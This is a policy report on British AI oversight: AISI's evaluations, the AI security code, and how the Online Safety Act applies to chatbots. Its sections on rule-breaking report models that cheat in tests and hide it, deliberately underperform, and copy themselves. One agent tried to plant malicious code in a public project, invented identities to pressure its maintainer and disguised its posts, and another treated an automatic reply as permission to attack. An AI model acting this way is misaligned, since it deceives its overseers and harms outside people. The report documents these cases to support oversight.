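In spring 2024 AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, free for anyone to use. A tester supplies tasks, specifies how the model should attempt them and which tools it may use, and chooses a way to score the answers. A university or another government can then run the same test on a different model and compare the results. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, as well as software for isolating the agents under test and for reading the long records of their actions.

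The institute also pays for work outside government. Its Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 projects and said that new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. An earlier programme chose 20 recipients for grants of up to £200,000 to work on protecting society from the effects of AI. The grants address a limit of AISI's own tests, which can detect misbehaviour in a model but can't show developers how to prevent it.

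### Two years of results

AISI's first joint tests with its American counterpart covered OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to share access, findings and staff. They tested both models before release, early enough for the developers to use the findings. They published the Claude results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after its release.

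The *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together results from more than 30 models. The best models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50 per cent by late 2025. In late 2023 they almost never finished a software task that would take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40 per cent of the time. In cybersecurity, the length of task that a model could complete alone was doubling about every eight months, which AISI called an upper bound on the doubling time. The estimate relies on experts' judgements of how long each task would take a person, so it is approximate.

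Models' success rate on the self-copying tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Models could also deliberately do badly in a test when researchers told them to, and a model that did so unprompted could hide a dangerous ability. AISI had not seen any model spontaneously try to copy itself or deliberately do badly in a test.

Safeguards improved, though unevenly. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards against certain malicious requests as they had needed for a model released six months earlier. But AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

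### Mythos and the harder ranges

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public for fear of what the model could do to computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its results six days later.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

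The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say how it would do against strong defences. The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the help of an American security company. Building it took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

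| Range | Model | Published in 2026 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | May | 3 of 10 |
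| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models with similar success rates. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45 per cent, each would score three or lower in about a quarter of such tests and six or higher in another quarter. The Zero Energy results do not have this problem, because one model failed every attempt and another succeeded in all of them.

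Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours. AISI had not planted a route into the network, so the model had to devise its own. The conditions still favoured it. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, no security staff were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting position than the designers had intended.

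The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. It expected freely downloadable models to have similar abilities during 2027, and told organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. The public versions of the newest models were already available, so AISI's results could not stop a release, but they gave companies a specific reason to repair their systems. Providing such reasons is probably AISI's most useful role at present.

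### Models that break the rules

A test cannot reliably measure a model's ability if the model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as a shortcut that goes outside the task or breaks its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Researchers had another AI system read the records of capture-the-flag exercises and mark such attempts, then checked its accuracy against examples they had found by hand.

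All the models sometimes cheated without being prompted. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks training methods account for much of the difference.

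When asked, the models did not reliably disclose the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system, and set off a security alert.

A worse case came to light on 28 July, the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents with their own agents. AISI had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access to download tools and switching off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

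In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within an hour, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

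AISI was partly to blame. It had not reconsidered internet access as models improved, it did not monitor the test live, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules. It has since promised tighter controls and real-time monitoring, and it plans an outside review by METR. A government safety body had exposed members of the public to an attack by a model it was testing, and no regulator had been supervising the work.

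AISI learned from earlier incidents how to test for this behaviour in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after researchers made the limits explicit in the instructions. The model often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

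The main doubt about these results is whether the model knew it was in a simulation. AISI has reason to take this seriously, because in an experiment that spring an agent in an isolated test environment worked out which organisation was running it and inferred a staff member's identity. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or may take risks because it thinks nothing is real.

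### The loss of access

In June 2026 the American government temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That month a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations to see Mythos and Fable before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

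Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September for approved partners only, and the institute did not get access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, following the *Financial Times*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. De Zoete later told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, so Anthropic had probably not singled out AISI.

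The American government's part became clearer three weeks later. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two smaller GPT-6 models. Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company confirmed the request to ITPro.

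AISI still had some access. It had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, shortly before its release. It also needed no permission to test models that developers let people download. In July it had found that the best of these performed about as well in cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Without access to closed models, the institute would therefore learn of a new danger only months after it first appeared.

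On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he was confident, after talks with the Americans, that testing would continue. But he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By December AISI had published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November.

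### A guest or an inspector

AISI's record is the best argument for voluntary testing. Companies have let its staff switch off their filters and attack the systems that monitor the companies' agents. A developer might show far less to an official who could fine it or block a product. The European Union already imposed legal duties on such developers in April 2026, but it was AISI that got access to Mythos Preview. AISI can also change its tests in weeks, whereas a regulator might have to consult first.

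However, needing a company's permission to test its models gives every future AISI director a reason to be gentler with that company. AISI's incident report is a good sign of its independence, because it attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to an Anthropic model when the institute needed Anthropic's permission to test the next one. The October package also tied other parts of the government's safety work to the same companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new state laboratory on biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who now leads international affairs at Anthropic, welcomed the laboratory on the company's behalf.

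Developers also control when AISI tests their models. Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in 2025. AISI has warned that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time to check whether a model cheated. A legal minimum testing period before release would address both problems.

In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison also supports his critics. An Act of Parliament allowed the first four factory inspectors to enter any mill without the owner's consent. AISI has about 25 times as many people but no legal power of entry.

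Legal powers would not have solved the problem of September 2026. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. If the White House ordered a company to withhold a model and British law required it to hand the model over, the company would probably obey the White House and stay out of the British market. A law would work better on a developer that wants British customers but finds testing inconvenient.

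The best arrangement is probably to give AISI a legal right to test frontier models for a fixed period before their release in Britain, and to give a separate regulator the power to block a release. Companies would then have less reason to hide problems from the testers, although they would still know that bad results could reach the regulator. Ministers had promised several times to establish the institute in law but had not done so by early December.

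A statute could also define AISI's duties to Parliament. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI took almost two months to confirm the request, then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), told de Zoete that public institutions should not work with Parliament in this way and gave him eight days to reply. De Zoete wrote to Byrne that month about the loss of access to Mythos 5.1. But no law requires AISI to report to Parliament every year, as MPs once wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to be required to do.

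## The government's security code and technical standards for AI

AISI tests the most capable models, but most British organisations that use AI buy it from somebody else and connect it to their own files. A hospital that does this needs to know how to stop an attacker from corrupting the system, stealing it or tricking it into revealing patients' records. The government has mainly offered advice. The NCSC published guidelines in November 2023, officials turned them into a code of practice in January 2025, and the code became a European standard that December. No British law requires anyone to follow these documents.

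### From guidelines to a code

The NCSC wrote the guidelines with its American counterpart. They cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems, and advise developers to build in security from the start. The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists agencies from 18 countries that endorsed them: Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration less than four weeks earlier, is not on the list. The endorsements did not commit any country to legislate.

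In May 2024 DSIT proposed to base a voluntary code on the guidelines and then take the code to an international standards body. It received 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), 80 per cent of those who answered the main question supported the plan. A minority wanted compulsory requirements immediately. Officials refused, citing the support for their plan, but respondents who supported a voluntary code had not necessarily rejected a compulsory one.

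Only 45 per cent thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, which the department described as a majority. It commissioned a separate implementation guide. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62 per cent expected some financial or other impact, but very few gave figures.

In response to the consultation, officials weakened some parts of the code and strengthened others. They cut back detailed provisions on testing, partly because there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. They also downgraded a requirement that operators be able to restore a system to a known good state. But they required developers to help customers check that a model is authentic, which had previously been only a recommendation.

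### What the code asks for

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, grouped into five phases of a system's life. It follows standards bodies in using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under the code, developers create or adapt a model, system operators install it in an organisation, and data custodians control the data it uses. A bank that adapts a model for its own staff is both a developer and an operator.

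| Phase | Principle | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Train staff about threats to AI | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators |
| Design | 3. Assess threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Make human responsibility possible | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Keep track of models, data and other assets | Developers, operators, data custodians |
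| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users | Mostly operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates | Developers, operators |
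| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models safely | Developers, operators |

One requirement is that developers who let customers query a model over the internet protect it against attacks by this route, for example by limiting the rate of queries. If a rival wanted to copy a model by training another on a million of its answers, a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account would mean that collecting them through one account took almost three years. But a rival with 500 fake accounts could finish in two days, so the developer would also need to look for accounts that behave alike.

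Developers must also publish a cryptographic hash for each part of a model that they give to others. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. A hospital that downloads a model can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one to check that it has the file the developer released. An authentic file may still contain a fault that the developer missed.

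The code also requires developers to document where they got public training data, because an attacker may have "poisoned" it by planting false or malicious material. For example, somebody could change a drug's dose on a medical website, wait for developers to copy the page, and then restore the correct figure. The code recommends recording each page's address and the date it was copied. If the website's owners later discover that the dose was wrong for one week in March, a developer with these records can check whether it copied the page that week.

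The code has 72 provisions, of which 49 include a requirement and 23 only make recommendations. It recommends independent security testing but does not require it. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but the code only recommends that they analyse the logs. DSIT's response to the consultation says that officials had made continuous monitoring of infrastructure a requirement, but the published code still only recommends it.

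Monitoring became more urgent in the summer of 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had attacked outside systems. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, called for real-time oversight and said that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. Officials had written the code mainly to protect AI from attackers, and their consultation left out the cyber risks that AI itself creates. The code does require developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its job, which would still help with a badly behaved agent.

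### The route through ETSI

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is based in France but is not an EU body, so British organisations remained members after Brexit. DSIT chose it because it gives industry a key role, provides its standards for free and usually works quickly.

ETSI published the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, less than three months after DSIT published the original. The implementation guide followed in May as TR 104 128. Between September and December, national standards organisations voted to make the specification a European Standard, which has a higher status. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, gives 8 December 2025 as the date of adoption. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

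ETSI made few changes to the text. It removed references to other British codes and added notes linking developers and operators to their roles under the EU's AI Act, but kept the balance between requirements and recommendations. One definition still mentions "the voluntary Code", apparently an oversight.

DSIT had promised to update the British code to match the standard. In May 2026, the web page for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still showed no updates since publication.

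### Law, contracts and insurance

The standard does not appear to have legal force in the EU either. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted it within weeks, and the EVS catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. National adoption is also weak evidence of use, since European standards bodies have to adopt such standards whether or not any local company wants them.

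The standard is more likely to become binding through contracts. It recommends that organisations check whether their suppliers follow it, so a large bank that adopted it could press dozens of smaller companies to adopt it too. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* reports that insurers are starting to consider how companies check their AI when deciding on cover, and that buyers are beginning to write AI governance into contracts. However, techUK represents companies that would benefit from this trend, and a supplier can meet a general requirement for good governance without following this standard.

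There is little evidence on adoption, and most of it is discouraging. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists the new security standard among several AI standards that had "not yet been widely adopted", though ETSI had first published it only five months earlier. In January 2026 the department was still trying to get more organisations to use the standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

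### Standards and assurance before 2025

Britain had tried voluntary standards for AI before. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in April 2016, while MPs were still taking evidence for their first report on AI. It advised designers to look for ethical hazards, such as a robot that deceives people or makes them too dependent on it, just as engineers look for physical hazards, such as moving parts that could crush a hand. The guide had no pass mark, so manufacturers could not earn a certificate for meeting it.

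In December 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a roadmap that proposed a market in AI assurance. Assurance means evaluating whether a system is trustworthy and works as intended, and communicating the result. For example, a council buying a chatbot to answer housing questions might pay an outside firm to check whether the chatbot gives wrong advice or reveals tenants' details. The council would then not have to rely on the seller's word alone, just as investors have an auditor to check a company's accounts.

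Auditors need standards to check AI systems against. In October 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory launched the AI Standards Hub, a website with a catalogue of AI standards, training and research. The Hub made standards easier to find but could not require anyone to use them.

According to DSIT, by 2024 the assurance market had 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion a year to the economy. The department thought it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell, which would require the market to grow about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. A techUK director quoted in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* expected much slower growth, six-fold in a decade.

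DSIT acknowledged the market's weaknesses. Buyers could not easily tell good assurance from bad, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. The department cited a finding that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools might use measures that could do harm. Assurance firms complained that companies would not show them the data and models they needed to examine. AISI has the same problem with frontier developers, but a small assurance firm has much less influence over its clients and depends on their fees.

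The department decided to start by setting standards for the people who check AI systems, and its plan did not include certifying AI products. In June 2026 it set up a consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for IT, to write a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics within a year. It also created an £11 million fund for new ways of testing AI.

### Certifying without an agreed test

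That caution is justified because the ETSI standard requires developers and operators to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but does not specify how many attacks a tester should try or how skilled the tester should be.

If one hostile prompt in a thousand gets past a chatbot's safeguards, a tester who tries 200 prompts has an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing (0.999^200), while one who tries 5,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance. The cheaper tester would probably certify the chatbot and the thorough one would almost certainly refuse, even though both had applied the same standard honestly. The company would therefore have an obvious reason to hire the cheaper one. A certificate that required a system to resist all skilled attackers, however, might be impossible to earn, because AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

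Other provisions are much easier to certify, because an inspector can quickly see whether a developer has published hashes or kept records of its training data. But the easiest provisions to check may not be the ones that matter most to a hospital worried about its patients' records.

ETSI has been preparing a separate document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system meets the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. An assessment would apply only to the version tested, and a developer may change its model afterwards. ETSI (2026) acknowledged this in January, when it published a method for continuous automated checks and said that occasional audits were no longer sufficient.

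Some companies will seek certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for which UKAS has been developing accreditation. Such a certificate shows that a company has proper procedures for managing its AI, but a customer could easily mistake it for proof that a particular product is secure.

### Influence without compulsion

Supporters of standards can cite smart devices as a precedent. In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code for products such as internet-connected cameras and doorbells, and ETSI turned it into a European standard in 2020. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that Australia's compulsory rules, in force from March 2026, are based on that standard. British officials had therefore influenced Australian law. Standards can also give Britain influence in the EU, where it no longer has a vote on legislation.

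But the same history shows the limits of voluntary rules. Too few manufacturers followed the 2018 code, so Parliament passed an Act in 2022 that made its most basic requirements compulsory, including a ban on easily guessed default passwords. Those requirements took effect in April 2024, five and a half years after the code. On the same timetable, the AI code would become law in the middle of 2030, and AI is changing much faster than internet-connected household devices.

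British officials wrote the text, and ETSI barely changed it. The consultation had already loosened it in some places and tightened it in others. These facts weaken the objection that industry writes the standards. Industry's influence could matter more in the document on assessment, because a lenient test would let companies claim to meet the standard with little effort.

According to the ETSI standard, AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after organisations apply its controls. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee, therefore went too far when he said that organisations could have "full confidence" in secure AI systems as a result of this work (quoted in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, 2026).

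The government could make more use of the standard without waiting for an agreed test. Some respondents to the 2024 consultation suggested using public procurement to promote the code. Departments could buy AI only from suppliers that publish hashes, document their training data and limit what their systems can access. DSIT replied only that it was working with colleagues on procurement.

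## Online safety law and chatbots

The AI security standard is voluntary, but social networks and search engines must obey the Online Safety Act 2023 or risk fines of up to a tenth of their worldwide revenue. Parliament did not design the Act for chatbots, and it covers only some of them. In January 2026, when people were using Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, Ofcom could investigate the social network where the pictures appeared but not the company that had built Grok.

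### From the white paper to the Act

Theresa May's government proposed the law in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019. Campaigners had pressed for it after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Ministers wanted companies to owe their users a duty of care, much as employers owe one to their staff. In November 2022, the same week that OpenAI released ChatGPT, ministers dropped the most disputed part of the bill, which covered material that was lawful but harmful to adults. The bill became law in October 2023, and most of its safety duties took effect in 2025.

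The Act regulates a company's systems and leaves decisions about individual posts to the company. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out the main duties. A service where users can see each other's posts must assess the risk that users will come across illegal material. It must take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, remove illegal material quickly once it knows about it, and give users a way to complain. For "priority" offences, such as sharing child abuse images or sharing intimate pictures without consent, it must also try to prevent people from seeing the material at all. A service that children are likely to use must separately assess the risks to them and use reliable age checks to keep them away from pornography.

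Ofcom recommends specific measures in codes of practice. A company that adopts them has met its duties, and one that uses other measures must be able to show that they work. Ofcom can fine a company that breaks the rules up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, though its fines have usually been far smaller. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* cites one of £1 million against AVS Group, which had failed to check the ages of visitors to its pornography sites. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to stop working with a service, or internet providers to block it.

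### Which chatbots the Act covers

In November 2024, Ofcom explained how the Act applied to chatbots in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users had also created chatbots that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, a murdered 16-year-old.

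The Act covers a chatbot service if users can share its output with each other on the service, or can create chatbots for other people to use, according to SCL's *This Week's Techlaw News Round-up* (2024). It therefore covered the imitations of the two girls. Ofcom also treats a chatbot as a search service if it can search more than one website or database, as the Jersey Evening Post's *Ofcom warns online platforms over generative AI tools* reported. Services that can generate pornography must check users' ages. The Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its user, does not search multiple websites and cannot produce pornography, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*.

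If a 14-year-old asks a chatbot for an extreme diet and it searches several websites to answer her, the company that runs it has a duty under the Online Safety Act to protect children from harmful results. If the chatbot gives the same advice from its training alone, and she cannot share the answer on the service, the company has no duty under the Act. This distinction made sense for social media, where the main danger was that one person's post would reach thousands of others, but it makes little sense for a chatbot, which can harm a user without involving anyone else.

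### Grok

Grok belongs to xAI, Musk's AI company, and has an account on X, his social network. Users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, many users asked it to remove the clothes from photographs of women.

Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok from the week to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81 per cent appeared to be women and 2 per cent appeared to be 18 or younger. The last figure is rough because Bouchaud used another AI model to judge ages. The study is good evidence of what people were using Grok for, but not of how many images were illegal, since a picture of somebody in a bikini is not necessarily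 against the law.

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X restricted the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, so fewer people could abuse them, but this did not stop the abuse. X later said it had blocked the account from putting real people into revealing clothes in images. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

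On 3 February Ofcom said that its investigation did not include xAI, because the Act limited what it could do about images created by standalone chatbots (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026)). For example, a man might ask Grok's account on X for a fake nude picture of a colleague, and the picture might appear under her post. X has a duty to reduce the risk of this and to take the picture down. If he instead uses Grok's own app and saves the picture to his phone, he may have committed a crime, since ministers brought an offence of creating such images into force early in 2026, but Ofcom could not hold xAI responsible for making the image.

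The ICO and the European Commission each opened their own investigation. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, Ofcom's researchers also tested X and Grok in February and March, using accounts Ofcom controlled.

Ofcom had said at the start that a provisional decision would take a few months, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Nine months later, on 14 October, it had not issued one, and it announced that it was narrowing the case. It had found that accounts without age checks could sometimes see pornography on X, for reasons not directly related to Grok, and X had fixed the problem. Ofcom therefore left undecided whether X had broken its duties to children and concentrated on illegal content. It promised another update by the end of the year.

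Ofcom must give X a full opportunity to respond, and a rushed decision might be overturned on appeal. But the pictures spread in about a week, so a ruling a year later can do little for the women in them. X changed the tool within days of Ofcom's first contact, when it was also under heavy public pressure. Those changes have so far protected people more than the formal procedure has.

### What Parliament changed

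In March 2026 ministers told peers that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to chatbots (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The government amended the Crime and Policing Bill, which had nearly completed its passage through the Lords, to include a power to correct this. The bill received royal assent on 29 April as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which deals with AI in several places.

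| Section | What it does | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating child abuse images | Not in force in August 2026 |
| 75 | Extends the ban on "paedophile manuals" to advice on creating such images | Not in force in August 2026 |
| 99 | Makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a "nudification" tool | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| 100 | Gives services 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the victim reports it | In force since 29 June 2026 |
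| 111–112 | Let ministers create a legal defence for authorised testers | Power in force since 29 June 2026; needs regulations |
| 248 | Lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services | Power in force since 29 April 2026; needs regulations |

Section 248 could have the widest effect. It defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate content with AI, which would include the standalone version of Grok. Ministers could require xAI to assess the risk that Grok will produce illegal images, and could let Ofcom fine the company if it did too little. But the power covers only illegal content and the use of AI to commit priority offences, so the 14-year-old's diet advice would probably still fall outside it. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have published draft regulations by then. In late November Ofcom still described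 the stronger rules on chatbots as a government plan.

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, creating child abuse images with AI was already illegal, but possessing a model specially trained to produce them was not. Section 72 makes possession a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. The tool must have been "made or adapted" for the purpose, so an ordinary image generator would not normally count just because somebody misused it.

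The nudification offence carries a maximum sentence of three years and does not cover possession. A court must ask whether a reasonable person would think the developer had made or supplied the tool for creating intimate images, so a developer cannot avoid liability by advertising the app as a joke. Developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool on anyone without consent. This gives developers of general image generators a strong reason to install filters, although no court has yet decided how good the filters must be.

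Under the 48-hour rule, services must also remove copies that are substantially the same as the reported image. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* adds that individuals can be criminally liable for failing to comply. Ofcom has separately asked platforms to use "hash matching", in which software compares each upload with a database of known images. This works well for old images that people repost, but badly for newly generated ones. CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reports that from early 2027, if Parliament approves, some services will also have to look for previously unseen child abuse images, and services will have to ban users who generate, upload or share such images.

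The Lords had wanted to go further. In March they voted to make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to develop or supply a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism or violence, even if the developer had not intended it (Simmons & Simmons' *AI View*, 2026). Ministers preferred to regulate chatbots through Ofcom, and the offence did not become law. Ministers were probably right, because AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so almost any developer might have been guilty.

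### Testing without committing a crime

British law prohibits making an indecent image of a child, including by computer, and it had no exception for safety research. A tester who asked a model for such an image would learn that the safeguards had failed only when the image appeared, and by then might have committed a serious offence. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from this testing or faced significant legal risk. They could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

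The bill at first allowed testing only for child abuse images. In November 2025 ministers widened it to cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and advice on grooming. They expected to authorise technology companies and child safety charities to do the testing. The head of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, said the change could be a vital step towards making products safe before release, as Greenberg reported in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*.

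The need for testing is growing. The foundation's analysts confirmed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*. Better detection may explain part of the rise in reported abuse. The Act allows ministers to permit testing but does not require developers to test their models.

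### Romantic companions

On 15 June 2026 Keir Starmer's government announced that it would ban under-16s from social media and under-18s from "romantic" companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. Simmons & Simmons reported that ministers planned to put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of the year, to take effect in spring 2027. The announcement did not change anyone's legal duties, and Starmer resigned a week later. Andy Burnham's government has kept the plan for under-16s and continued to promise tougher rules for children online. Ministers can act by regulation because a second Act passed in April, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, gave them new powers over children's use of online services.

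Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, published in November 2026, found that 81 per cent of UK children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of these users, 9 per cent, or about 7 per cent of all children in that age group, had used one for company or someone to talk to. Among chatbot users aged 13 to 17, 35 per cent had tried role play. Ofcom acknowledged that companion chatbots can help people, but warned of harmful content such as material on eating disorders.

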